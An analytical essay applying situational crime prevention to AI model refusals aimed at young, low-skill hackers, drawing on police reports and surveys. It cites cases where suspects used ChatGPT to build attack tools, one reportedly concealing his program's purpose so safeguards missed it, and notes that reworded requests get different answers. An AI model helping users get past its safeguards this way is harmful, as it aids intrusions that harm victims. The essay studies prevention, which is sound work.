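# Do AI model refusals prevent crime by young and low-skill hackers?

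## Situational crime prevention and what happens when a model refuses

A refusal is a reply in which an AI model declines all or part of a request. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse to help with crimes such as breaking into computers and writing malicious software. They also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous text and bans for users who keep asking.

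Some people who run into these safeguards are teenagers and unskilled adults who try hacking out of curiosity, for status or for quick money. These low-skill offenders rely on tools, scripts or services that they could not build themselves. They often start with a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, argue that generative AI goes further than such services because it lets people with little technical knowledge act without a criminal supplier. They want to prevent misuse as well as prosecute it.

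Most of the strong evidence on whether refusals prevent crime by young and low-skill hackers comes from outside AI, from police work against booters and from experiments with online warnings. Situational crime prevention is the theory that connects this evidence to chatbots. It tries to reduce crime by changing the immediate setting so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward or is harder to excuse.

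### Offenders as people who choose

Situational crime prevention came out of the Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department, in the 1970s. Ronald Clarke, a researcher there, had studied young people who ran away from training schools and found that the school's regime explained their running away better than their personalities and backgrounds did. Most criminologists then looked for the causes of crime in dispositions, the lasting traits and social influences that make one person more likely to offend than another. They thought a physical obstacle, such as a speed hump, merely suppresses an impulse that will come out somewhere else. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, proposed that prevention should start instead from the choices offenders make.

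Clarke and Cornish (1985), in *Modeling Offenders' Decisions*, developed this proposal into what became the rational choice perspective. The theory assumes only that offenders make broadly rational choices. A model of those choices can be incomplete and still be good enough for policy, provided that it deals with one kind of crime at a time. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, describes crime as an attempt to meet commonplace needs, for money, status, sex or excitement, through decisions that are sometimes quite rudimentary and are constrained by limited time, ability and information. Beginners at hacking are severely short of information. They may not know which tools exist, which of them work, or whether using them is legal. A chatbot is an easy source of this information, so a refusal is relevant to one of the constraints Clarke describes.

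Clarke and Cornish also distinguished decisions about involvement in crime from decisions about the criminal event. Involvement is the slow process of taking up a kind of crime, continuing it and eventually giving it up, and disposition, upbringing and friends matter a great deal to it. The event is a single offence, which the offender decides on quickly and mostly from his immediate circumstances, and opportunity matters most here.

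The best-known evidence that opportunity affects whether a crime happens, and not only when and where, comes from motorcycle helmet laws. West Germany began to enforce these laws in 1980 and tightened them over the following years. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012) reproduces figures showing that motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts were about 6,000 higher in 1986 than in 1980 and bicycle thefts were about 57,000 lower, so other thefts did not offset most of the fall. Clarke argues that many of the motorcycle thefts were unplanned. A youth who takes a motorcycle on impulse seldom has a helmet with him, and police will notice him riding without one. The laws were not designed to stop theft, and any thief could have got around them by bringing a helmet.

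A case closer to software involved American mobile phone companies, which lost as much as $800 million in 1996 to fraudsters who cloned phones. The companies then changed their systems, which removed the opportunity itself, and the problem disappeared. A refusal from one chatbot closes one route to a capability that other sites, forums and models may still supply, so in that respect it looks more like the helmet.

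In 2012, Clarke made some bold claims based on cases like these, including that easy opportunities can draw people with no prior disposition into crime. He conceded that the evidence for his claims needed strengthening.

### Five ways to change the choice

Clarke's 1992 list of situational techniques had twelve ways to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. By 1997 he and Ross Homel had added techniques for removing excuses, bringing the total to sixteen. The psychologist Richard Wortley then objected that settings do more than offer opportunities, since they can also prompt, pressure or provoke people into crimes they had not been considering. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted part of the criticism and added a fifth category, reducing provocations. This brought the list to its present twenty-five techniques, five in each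 category. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource for police and students, publishes them as a one-page grid, *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. Its examples are mostly physical, but each category has counterparts online.

The most familiar technique is raising effort. A website that asks for a one-time code as well as a password makes a stolen password much less useful. A company can raise risk by putting a notice on its server that warns intruders that someone is watching. No More Ransom, run by Europol, the Dutch police and two security firms, cuts rewards by giving ransomware victims free tools to unlock their files, so that fewer have a reason to pay. A gaming platform might reduce provocations by muting abuse between rival players before one knocks the other offline. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023)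 studied police adverts that appeared when people searched for attack services and stated that such attacks are illegal. These adverts remove an excuse, because people who have read them can no longer say they didn't know.

For young hackers, the rewards of crime should be defined broadly. The POP Center's *Step 40*, part of a manual for police analysts, lists excitement, revenge and respect from peers among the benefits of crime. This makes refusals harder to design, because getting past an obstacle can also earn respect.

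Cornish and Clarke think some of the five ways deserve more weight than others. Effort, risk and reward matter to every offender, while provocations and excuses matter to certain people in certain circumstances. They describe three types of offender to show who these people are. The predatory offender has settled on crime and has few scruples, so only effort, risk and reward will influence him. The mundane offender is a mostly law-abiding person who cheats on expenses or drives home drunk, and needs an excuse to do it. The provoked offender reacts to pressure that he did not seek out.

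Beginners fall outside this scheme, but Cornish and Clarke return to them several times because their readiness to offend is provisional and easy to disrupt. They describe the beginner as "easily influenced and easily dissuaded", which is encouraging for anyone designing a safeguard. But they also warn that beginners may not be the people who commit the serious or persistent crime, and that a measure that works on them can raise false hopes about everyone else. A refusal could therefore turn away many curious teenagers and leave the total harm from hacking almost unchanged.

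### What happens to a harmful request

A commercial chatbot service can block or limit a request at several points. An input filter, usually a smaller program that classifies messages as harmless or dangerous, may block the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model's training may lead it to refuse or to give a safe completion, a reply that helps as far as is safe and leaves out the harmful detail. For example, the model might explain how denial-of-service attacks work and how to defend against them without providing a working tool. An output filter may then check the draft reply and withhold it. Some services instead hand the conversation to a weaker model, which can discuss the subject but is less able to help with an attack. Separately, the company may warn the account's owner, suspend or close the account, and in grave cases inform the police.

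Criminologists drew up the grid of techniques for pubs, buses and car parks, and fitting it to a chatbot takes some judgement.

| Response | Main way it changes the choice | Nearest technique in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Raises effort; removes an excuse if it gives the reason | Control tools and weapons; alert conscience |
| Input or output filter | Raises effort | Control access; screen exits |
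| Safe completion | Raises effort; avoids some of the provocation of a flat no | Censor details of modus operandi |
| Handover to a weaker model | Raises effort; cuts the reward, since the result is poorer | Control tools and weapons |
| Account action | Raises risk; raises effort if the user needs a new account | Reduce anonymity; strengthen formal surveillance |

Every row of the table involves effort, but only the last involves risk, and that row depends on the company keeping control of the service. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision, may still refuse requests as it was trained to, but its maker can't close the user's account.

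Two entries in the original grid closely resemble a refusal. One is restricting spray paint sales to juveniles, which the grid lists as a way of controlling tools. The shopkeeper does not have to find out whether a fourteen-year-old wants to paint a train or a model aeroplane. The other is censoring details of how offenders carried out a crime (their modus operandi), which the grid places under provocations because its purpose is to discourage imitation.

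A redirection is a reply that points the user to a lawful way of meeting the same interest or to a source of help. It falls under "assist compliance" in the grid, where the examples are litter bins and public lavatories. People have fewer excuses for breaking a rule when it is easy to follow. A practice range, where a teenager may legally attack a test machine, works in roughly the same way for hacking.

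### Fear or trouble

Deterrence prevents an offence through the fear of being caught or punished. Friction is the time, money and trouble that a safeguard adds to an offence without making it impossible. A simplified version of the economic model of crime keeps the two apart. A person offends if

*b > e + p × s*

where *b* is the benefit he expects, *e* the effort, *p* the chance of punishment as he sees it and *s* how bad the punishment would be. Friction raises *e*. Deterrence raises *p* or *s*.

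A refusal can stop someone through friction or deterrence. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks for a tool to knock a classmate offline and the model declines in one sentence. He may give up because looking elsewhere is tedious, which is friction, or because he suspects that someone at the company will read his message, which is deterrence even if nobody ever reads it. The German helmet law could also work in both ways, since a would-be motorcycle thief had to go home for a helmet or ride without one and risk a police stop. Cornish and Clarke point out that a single cue often carries several meanings and that different offenders respond to different ones. This makes it hard to establish afterwards why a measure worked.

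A refusal that only adds friction loses its effect once an equally good alternative is easy to find, whereas one that frightens a person may put them off the whole idea. But that fear depends on believing that somebody is watching, and the belief fades as users discover that nothing happens to them after a refusal. A company could separate the two effects by withholding the same content from two groups of users and mentioning monitoring to only one.

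Where deterrence does operate, the chance of punishment matters more than its harshness, although in the formula above doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *s*. Offenders do not seem to weigh the two equally. Clarke reported in 1997 that offenders who were interviewed paid much closer attention to the immediate chance of getting caught than to the punishment they might receive later. A theory of limited information would predict this, since a burglar can see a lit window but few burglars know the sentencing tables. What offenders say in interviews is weaker evidence than a change in what they do. Clarke also cites random breath testing in New South Wales, which made drunk drivers far more likely to face a test. After it was introduced in 1982, alcohol-related fatal crashes fell by more than a third compared with the three years before, and they stayed down while the police kept up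 a high level of testing.

Online, arithmetic gives another reason to focus on the certainty of punishment rather than its severity. Moneva and Leukfeldt note the argument that potential cybercriminals see little risk of detection. If a teenager puts his chance of punishment at one in a thousand, doubling the sentence barely changes the punishment he expects on average, and legislators can double a sentence only a limited number of times. Raising his estimate to one in ten multiplies that expected punishment by a hundred. A suspended account is a trivial punishment compared with a criminal conviction, but it can follow within minutes and almost every time. A refusal that quotes the maximum prison term for computer misuse relies on severity, the weaker deterrent of the two.

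The wording of a refusal also matters. Cornish and Clarke warn that petty, dictatorial or plainly unenforceable rules may provoke even the mundane offender into defiance, and that a sign about shoplifting can give someone the idea to shoplift. Wortley had argued that conspicuous obstacles may challenge a committed offender to try harder. A refusal that scolds a user who asked out of idle curiosity could provoke defiance or give them the idea of committing a crime.

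### Is a refusal situational prevention at all?

Clarke's 1997 definition of situational crime prevention is stricter than loose use of the term suggests. A measure must target a highly specific form of crime and change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. It must also make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders.

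A general rule against "hacking" is not specific enough, since it covers everything from password theft to a school prank, and these offences depend on different opportunities. A filter built to recognise requests for denial-of-service tools is more specific. Trained refusals are also less systematic than a lock, because the same request may get a different answer if it is reworded or made on another day. A model cannot tell a criminal from a student of computer security, but situational measures have always worked on what Cornish and Clarke call an "unidentified offender", and a steering lock inconveniences the car's owner too. Inconvenience to lawful users is a fair objection to a badly aimed refusal, but it does not take refusals outside the theory.

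The phrase "immediate environment" is harder to apply. Clarke gives the example of a notice that reads "Shoplifting is stealing". In a shop with a high risk of theft, the notice counts as situational prevention because people see it while they are deciding whether to steal. On a school notice board, it is an attempt to change pupils' dispositions, which is a different kind of prevention. Moneva and Leukfeldt apply the same reasoning to the police adverts. An advert is situational prevention for somebody who is ready to buy an attack and may see it seconds before the crime. Somebody who is only looking for information may see it weeks or months before he commits a crime, if he ever does. Moneva and Leukfeldt prefer to call this second case nudging, which means steering people's decisions by arranging how their options appear while leaving them free to choose.

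Requests to a model cover the same range. "What is a booter?" may come from a thirteen-year-old who has just lost a game and will soon lose interest. A request to repair a broken attack script that already contains the target's address comes from someone in the middle of an offence. Refusing to repair the script is situational prevention on any reading. Refusing to explain the word "booter" is harder to classify. It comes too early to be situational prevention, and it isn't a nudge because it removes an option, while a nudge leaves every option open.

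The timing rule is less rigid in practice than in the definition, though. Banning the sale of spray paint to minors is one of the twenty-five techniques, even though a boy might not plan to use the paint until days after he buys it. The sale is tied to the crime because the crime requires paint. Criminologists who study complicated offences divide them into scripts, which are sequences of stages from planning through the act to the covering of tracks, and look for a stage to block. On that approach, refusing a request counts as control of a tool if the answer would supply something the offence needs, however many days remain before the attack. If the answer would supply only general understanding, the person is still at the stage that Clarke and Cornish call involvement. According to Cornish and Clarke, his scruples carry the most weight at that stage, and a reason not to offend or a lawful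 alternative can then influence him more than an obstacle can.

### The experimental record

Researchers have evaluated situational prevention of burglary, car theft and fare dodging for decades, but the record for cybercrime is short. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, included only studies that measured cybercrime before and after an intervention and compared the result with a control group. The only studies that qualified were experiments with warning banners, short texts that appear when someone tries to enter a system or a website. Criminologists have used banners mainly to raise the perceived risk of detection and to remove excuses, so these experiments covered only a few of the twenty-five techniques.

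Most of the banner experiments used honeypots, decoy computers that researchers set up for intruders to attack. Intruders were randomly shown a deterrent message, a neutral message or no message. Some banners reduced the number of intrusions or of commands that intruders typed, and others made no difference. More consistently, intruders who saw a warning stayed for less time. In the only experiment on a website offering barely legal pornography, a deterrent message halved the number of visits. NSCR called the research "still in its infancy". Some of the honeypot results are less reliable than the experiments' design suggests. Moneva and Leukfeldt mention that critics doubt the studies could tell human intruders from automated programs, which do not read warnings.

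Later work has added more discussion than evidence. In their systematic review *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2023) describe growing interest among researchers and practitioners, and proposals for applying the techniques to computer crime. Moneva and Leukfeldt complained in 2023 that rigorous evaluations were still scarce, and their own study of police adverts in six countries produced mixed results.

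The banner experiments apply only partly to AI models. A banner does not make a system harder to access, so any effect must come from raising the perceived risk or removing an excuse. The experiments are therefore a fair test of the words in a refusal, but they do not test the effect of withholding help, and the table above suggests that withholding help is most of what model safeguards do.

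## How young people are drawn into hacking

For young hackers, the slow process that Clarke and Cornish called involvement often starts around an online game. The National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime in Britain, gave an early account of this route in *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017). Its analysts drew on academic studies, police intelligence and interviews with offenders, and they named the small number of interviews as a limitation.

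Many of these offenders began on game-cheating websites or on forums about "modding" (altering a game's software), according to the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. A large proportion later joined criminal hacking forums. Hacking tools were easy to get. The Independent's *Teenagers require 'very little skill' to become cybercriminals, report reveals* quotes the agency's finding that beginners could start breaking the law after "a small payment (or often no payment)".

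### From a lost game to a first attack

The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), which covers people aged 10 to 21, found the main routes into hacking broadly unchanged from five years earlier and described them in more detail.

Young offenders are often victims first. In one common case, an opponent uses a booter to force a player offline in the middle of a match. The player, who is sometimes still at primary school, wants to know how the opponent did it, so he finds a booter and experiments. Some players then use it on others, for revenge or to win. In another common case, someone takes over a secondary school pupil's gaming or social media account. The culprit is often someone the pupil knows, and the pupil learns the method to retaliate.

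Gaming forums often share a website with hacking forums. Players can meet experienced offenders there and learn that the same techniques work against bigger targets. Most young people stop before attacking those targets, either after the police contact them or when they leave the groups that encouraged them. Of 67 young people in the denial-of-service cases the agency examined, eight went on to more serious cybercrime. The agency thinks the main difference may be a real interest in computing, since breaking into a network takes far more skill than paying for a booter. Many of the more skilled offenders had practised on their own school.

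This account is based on the histories of known offenders, which limits what it can prove. In 2019, 72% of British children aged 12 to 15 played games online, so most teenage hackers would have been gamers even if games had nothing to do with crime. Women and girls make up about 40% of British gamers but less than 1% of the people referred to the police prevention programme for cybercrime. The agency itself says that the vast majority of players never move on to cybercrime.

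### How many young people do it

Surveys find many more young offenders than the police do. The Dutch justice ministry's research centre, WODC (2024), surveyed a random sample of people aged 10 to 23. It found that 3% of those aged 10 to 12, 7% of those aged 12 to 18 and 5.1% of those aged 18 to 23 admitted to some form of cybercrime in the previous year. Much of this was minor, such as logging into someone else's account without permission. Only 0.2% of the 12 to 18 group admitted to something as serious as sending a virus. Among the young adults, women admitted to cybercrime as often as men, which is hard to reconcile with the British referrals unless women commit kinds of offence that the police seldom notice.

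The police see only a small and selected part of young people's hacking. Dutch police dealt with 370 suspects in regular cybercrime cases in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice and Security's progress letter to parliament, *Voortgangsbrief integrale aanpak cybercrime* (2026). The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2024* (2024) reported that half of the suspects who appear before a judge are under 25. In Britain, the average suspect in the National Crime Agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*. That average partly reflects where police look. Almost everyone the agency's own cyber unit identified between 2017 and 2020 had done something that required little skill, such as buying a booter attack, while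 schools and local police were more likely to report pupils who had broken into a network or an account.

Schools are also where the lack of skill is most obvious. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, analysed 215 personal data breaches that insiders caused in education between January 2022 and August 2024. Its *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025) found that students caused 57% of them. The analysis covered only insider breaches, so it does not show that students cause most school data breaches. Stolen login details were behind 30% of the incidents, and students were responsible for nearly all of these, often because they had guessed a weak password or found one on a piece of paper. Such thefts made up about half of the incidents students caused. Only 5% of all the incidents involved sophisticated techniques.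 A chatbot's refusal could have prevented few of these breaches, because pupils don't need a chatbot's help to guess a weak password or use one they have found.

### Curiosity, standing and money

Most of the people whom British police have warned or invited to workshops got involved in cybercrime out of curiosity, to prove themselves or to complete a challenge, rather than for money. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) takes this finding from earlier research, not from its own survey of some of these people. The ICO also lists dares, revenge and rivalry as motives. An AI model's refusal does not affect all of these motives in the same way.

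Curiosity is the easiest motive to satisfy lawfully. A young person who wants to know how an attack works may be content with a good explanation, and one who wants to try it may enjoy attacking a practice system as much as a real target. The National Crime Agency found that many young people with these interests did not know they could use them in a security job. A refusal that offers no alternative does not satisfy that curiosity, and it may even make hacking more attractive to someone who wants a challenge. Bada and colleagues mention two theories of why programmes to prevent offline crime sometimes increase it. One is that forbidding something makes it more tempting, and the other is that official attention becomes a badge of honour.

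Revenge and rivalry are urgent motives, but they often fade quickly. A player who has just lost a match unfairly wants to retaliate immediately, but may not care by the next day. If an AI model refuses to help him, the trouble of finding another tool may be enough to stop him.

A refusal can do less about a teenager's wish for status among his peers, because it happens in a private conversation and doesn't change what his friends admire. The agency considers recognition and belonging likely to be key reasons why some offenders progress, especially those who are isolated offline. A team, a competition or a mentor might give him the same recognition for something legal.

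A financial motive is a warning sign of further offending. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people referred to the British prevention programme. Of the 15 who already had a record of making false representations for gain, six (40%) committed another proven offence of some kind, compared with 13.4% of the rest. The group is small, but the result fits the view of the programme's staff, who had told the agency they think people who hack for money need a different approach from those who hack out of curiosity, with clearer warnings about penalties, closer supervision and legitimate ways to earn. People who expect to make money also have a reason to pay for a tool when a free one refuses a request.

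### Why it may not feel like a crime

In the 2017 interviews, many offenders thought of hacking as victimless. Someone who knocks a player offline sees only a name disappear from the screen, not the person affected. Bada and colleagues connect this belief to the online disinhibition effect, the tendency of people who hide their identity online to do things they would not do in person.

Anonymity also makes punishment seem unlikely. According to the National Crime Agency's 2022 assessment, young offenders wrongly believe that their offences are too small to interest the police. They expect to stay hidden online and think their age will protect them from punishment.

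Young people can also be confused about what is legal. Booter websites advertise their services as legal tools for testing a network, and players discuss them openly, so a beginner may take them for an ordinary part of gaming. An offence can look even more innocent when it involves no hacking tool. In one of the agency's examples for parents, Adam watches a friend type a username and password, and later uses them without permission to read the friend's messages. Studies that Bada and colleagues reviewed found that even university students were confused about cybercrime law.

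The agency's 2022 assessment is inconsistent about how many offenders know the law. It states in one place that most offenders who use booters in gaming do not know they are committing a crime, and in another that only a minority do not know. If most are ignorant, an AI model could prevent many offences with almost no effort by mentioning the law when it refuses. If most know the law but doubt that anyone will enforce it, mentioning it will achieve little, because it will not make the risk of punishment believable.

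One offender in the 2017 interviews, a member of a hacking collective who sold attack tools, said a police warning would have made him stop. This is encouraging, but it is one man's recollection, given to police officers.

### Learning alone or from other people

There are two accounts of how beginners learn to hack, and the importance of a chatbot depends on which is right. In the first, the beginner learns alone. He sees something that interests him, searches for it, watches a video and tries it out. A chatbot can answer his first questions and any follow-ups, so a refusal would reach him early. In the second, he learns from other people. A friend mentions a tool, someone on a forum shows him how it works, and others praise the result. A chatbot matters little here because he already gets ideas, help and praise from the people around him.

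The second account draws on social learning theory, a long-standing theory in criminology which holds that people learn criminal behaviour through contact with others who practise it. Kopsaj (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, applies the theory to hacking and points out that the "peers" are now often anonymous accounts on the messaging services Telegram and Discord. Recommendation algorithms also influence what young people see there, and how often. Her article is theoretical, but other research gives the social account some support. The 2017 assessment described the hacking community as "highly social", and Bada and colleagues report that contact with antisocial peers strongly predicts cybercrime. This does not show that the contact causes cybercrime, because a teenager who already likes hacking will look for others who do.

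The strongest evidence that young offenders learn on their own comes from the 2022 assessment. They often learned to use tools such as booters from online videos before they spoke to anyone on a forum. The agency was almost certain that step-by-step videos had made it easier to start.

The same assessment suggests how the two accounts fit together. Beginners tended to learn from discussions on gaming forums that such tools existed and where to buy them. Other people gave them the idea and made it seem normal, and they got the instructions from a video. A case in the ICO's analysis combines both in the same way. Three Year 11 pupils, aged 15 or 16, used password-breaking tools from the internet to break into a system with information on more than 1,400 students. They said they were interested in security and wanted to test their skills, and two of them belonged to a hackers' forum.

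A chatbot could replace an instructional video more easily than it could replace friends who encourage hacking. A refusal therefore withholds instructions from someone who may already have the idea and the encouragement. This matters more for offences that take knowledge, such as breaking into a network, than for using a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. A booter customer needs to know little more than the website's address.

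### Growing out of it

Most people who break the law as teenagers later stop, a process criminologists call desistance. Offending rises from late childhood, peaks in the later teens and then falls, a pattern they call the age-crime curve. In 1993 the psychologist Terrie Moffitt explained the curve by dividing offenders into two groups. The larger group offends only in adolescence. A much smaller group shows problem behaviour in childhood, keeps offending into adulthood and commits a large share of all crime.

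Hackers seem to follow a similar curve, perhaps slightly later. *Jong op het verkeerde pad* (Middeldorp, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study of the cost of adolescent crime, cites research on the records of 323 criminal hackers. For 76% of them, offending peaked at around age 20 and then declined. About 4% still had a raised risk of offending later in life. The authorities had identified all 323, but few hackers are ever caught, and the rest may behave differently.

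Surveys avoid that problem. The 2026 evaluation of the British programme cites an estimate that 1.14% of young people persisted in cyber offending between the ages of 14 and 17, based on a survey that follows children born around the millennium. According to the ICO, about 5% of 14-year-olds admit hacking. If the two figures count roughly the same acts, which they may not, more than three quarters of the 14-year-olds who hack have stopped within three years, and most of those have probably never met a police officer.

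The British police figures are lower still. Of the 1,041 people in the evaluation, only six had committed another proven computer misuse offence by September 2025. But all 1,041 had been referred to the programme and there was no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of the result was due to the programme and how much to people simply growing up. The figure also leaves out offences that nobody detected or prosecuted.

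Some researchers doubt that the standard explanations of why people stop offending apply to hackers. A job, for example, usually helps people to stop, but the National Crime Agency notes that work can also provide the access and skills for cybercrime. Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, argue that crimes which depend on computers differ from other crimes in important ways. They tested this on Dutch records of 870 adults suspected of cybercrime and more than 1.1 million suspected of traditional crime, examining how each person's offending changed with their circumstances at home and at work.

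If most young offenders stop anyway, a safeguard that merely delays them could prevent offences. Suppose a person commits *r* offences a year from the age at which he starts to the age at which he stops. His total is

*r × (stopping age − starting age)*

so a delay of *d* years prevents *r × d* offences, provided that he still stops at the same age. Middeldorp and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 43,338 offenders of all kinds which gives some idea of *r*. People who started before 18 committed about 1.0 recorded offences a year, and people who started later committed about 0.9. On those figures, delaying a start by one year would prevent about one recorded offence. But people who start early also differ from late starters in other ways, so delaying them might not turn them into late starters.

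A refusal is unlikely to delay anyone by a year. Shorter delays can still work if the wish to offend fades quickly. If half of the people with a certain motive lose it in a period *h*, the share who lose it during a delay of length *d* is

*1 − 2^(−d/h)*

Delay is much more likely to deter an angry player than a teenager with a lasting fascination with computers. If half of all quarrels over a game are forgotten within a day, a one-week delay would outlast 99% of them, and a one-hour delay only about 3%. If an interest in hacking has a half-life of two years, a one-week delay would make a difference to fewer than one person in a hundred. These half-lives are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic.

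Growing older will not reduce offending much over such short periods, and for the youngest it may increase it. If offending by hackers peaks at around 20, a 14-year-old who waits a year is closer to the peak. The peak may come earlier among the less skilled. In the British programme, the rate of proven reoffending of any kind was highest among people referred at 14 or 15, at 19.4%, compared with 11.9% among those referred between 18 and 24.

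### The teenager in an extortion group

Teenagers who extort companies for a living have little in common with curious beginners of the same age. Dutch police and prosecutors describe a new generation of Western cybercriminals who want money and status, meet in loose online networks and steal data and cryptocurrency. The police's head of cybercrime said in DutchNews' *Cybercrime and online fraud hit 2.5 million people in 2025* (2026) that they are between 11 and 25 years old and that many were lured in through games such as Roblox, Fortnite and Minecraft. The Dutch ministry's letter names one of these networks, the Hacker Com, whose members extort large organisations with stolen data. Police believe that a Dutch gang using the name ShinyHunters was behind this year's attack on the telecoms company Odido, which exposed the data of 6.2 million customers. The gang demanded €1 million, and Odido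 refused to pay.

*The Rise of Youth Cybercrime*, a brief from the US think tank New America, describes how hacking groups recruit young people. It draws on forum observation and conversations with people aged 18 to 30 on four continents, so it describes a common pattern but does not measure how common it is. The pattern starts when a teenager asks for help with a game or a recruiter approaches him in a public channel. The conversation moves to private messages, where the recruiter shares a small script or tool and may not explain what it does. The recruiter then assigns simple tasks, such as passing on links, and some recruits go no further. Those who prove reliable gain access to a semi-private group, where they take on a role and earn public praise. Finally, they move to invitation-only channels, which they can join because an existing member vouches for them.

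By that stage, skill is no longer the main barrier. The brief argues that once criminals sell an ability as a service, progress "depends less on skill acquisition and more on social onboarding". One member of a group can write software while another talks employees into giving up their passwords. Lapsus$, a mostly teenage group, got into large companies by deceiving people as well as by technical methods. Arion Kurtaj, a British member, had started hacking at 11. His attack on the video game company Rockstar Games cost it $5 million and took up thousands of hours of staff time. In 2023, when he was 18, a court sent him to a secure hospital.

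A model's refusal to write a script matters less to someone who belongs to a hacking group, because he can ask another member for one or buy it. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026) finds a supply chain of cooperating offenders and criminal services behind almost every attack. It also calls AI a catalyst that makes attacks faster and more numerous, so safeguards may still slow a group down. They do not affect the friendships, reputation and income that keep a teenager in the group.

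Early recruitment is a better time to intervene, because the recruit is still a beginner and may not know what he has joined. A teenager who can ask a chatbot a harmless question about modding does not have to ask a stranger on Discord, and a refusal could send him back there. If a recruiter has already sent him a script, he may ask a chatbot what it does before he runs it. If the script steals passwords, telling him so would protect him better than refusing to discuss it.

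## What AI adds for a beginner

A model's refusal should matter most to a beginner who has no hacking group to turn to. Even then, it can stop an attack only if the help it withholds would have made a difference. Researchers call that difference uplift: the extra success a person has at a task with a model, compared with the same person's other resources. If *p₁* is his chance of succeeding with the model and *p₀* is his chance with search engines, videos and ready-made tools, then

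*uplift = p₁ − p₀*

Suppose a teenager would succeed 60% of the time with a chatbot and 55% of the time without one. If he tries anyway after a refusal, a safeguard that never fails would prevent only one success in every twenty attempts. If his chance without the chatbot were 5%, it would prevent eleven.

The formula covers a single attempt, so it leaves out scale. With a model, someone who can already hack may also be able to attack many more targets in the same time.

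### Hackers who used AI models

Four of the best-known cases come from police in Japan and South Korea. The press reported them around the time of the arrests, before any court had tested the allegations.

In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 on suspicion of using other people's logins to take out mobile phone contracts with Rakuten Mobile. According to The Japan Times, police believe the boys obtained about 2,500 contracts in six months and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency, though the arrests concerned only 105 contracts. Police sources said the boys admitted the allegations, and one said he had wanted attention on social media for a sophisticated crime. The 16-year-old led the work on a program that logged in and took out the contracts automatically. The program involved ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT wrote the code or ran as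 part of it, and there is no report that it refused any request.

It is also unknown how well the 16-year-old could already program. But the crime depended on passwords, which the boys had bought from someone they met on Telegram. Police found about 3.3 billion sets of IDs and passwords on the boys' computers. The boys took out about 14 contracts a day, so the program may mainly have saved them tedious work. Software that fills in web forms also has many lawful uses, so it is hard to recognise when a request for it is criminal.

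The second Japanese suspect was already an experienced programmer. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) describes a boy from Osaka who had been programming since primary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. Police allege that in January 2025 he and an unidentified accomplice took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, an internet cafe chain, and forced the company to suspend part of its app. He announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun. Nobody has confirmed any misuse of the records.

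Police believe he created and modified his program with ChatGPT's help, without making its purpose clear. If they are right, the safeguards failed to detect what he was doing. But as a prize-winning programmer, he could probably have written the program himself, so a refusal might have delayed him by only a few evenings.

The Bandai Channel case is harder to judge. Police suspect a 15-year-old of using ChatGPT to build software that attacked this anime streaming service, and he faces a charge of obstructing business. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) calls him a self-taught programmer. That could mean years of practice or a few weeks with a chatbot, and ChatGPT would have contributed much more if he had only a few weeks. The company had to suspend the service for a time, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000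 Accounts Affected*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. Neither source mentions a refusal.

The suspect in Seoul is a 32-year-old man whom police call the leader of a group of seven. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reported that he had studied art and sport and learned hacking from videos and blogs, but had also carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022. 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, announced in the headline that "anyone can hack" had become reality because the man had not studied information technology, but that description leaves out his security work.

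Police say the group stole 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026. The victims included hospitals, universities and private academies, and some of the academies' records were about children. The group demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of its victims, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

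This case allows a rough comparison of one man's hacking before and after he adopted AI. According to 何, he began using an AI coding agent and an automated security-testing system at the end of August 2026. He then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, or about 41 a month. That leaves about 30 victims for the previous year, or two or three a month, so his rate rose roughly sixteenfold. AI may not account for all of the increase, since he also had another year's practice and police may find it easier to trace recent break-ins. He was already breaking into organisations before he had the AI tools, so the uplift was in scale. There is no report of whether the coding agent refused any of his requests.

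### The amateur who reached 14 companies

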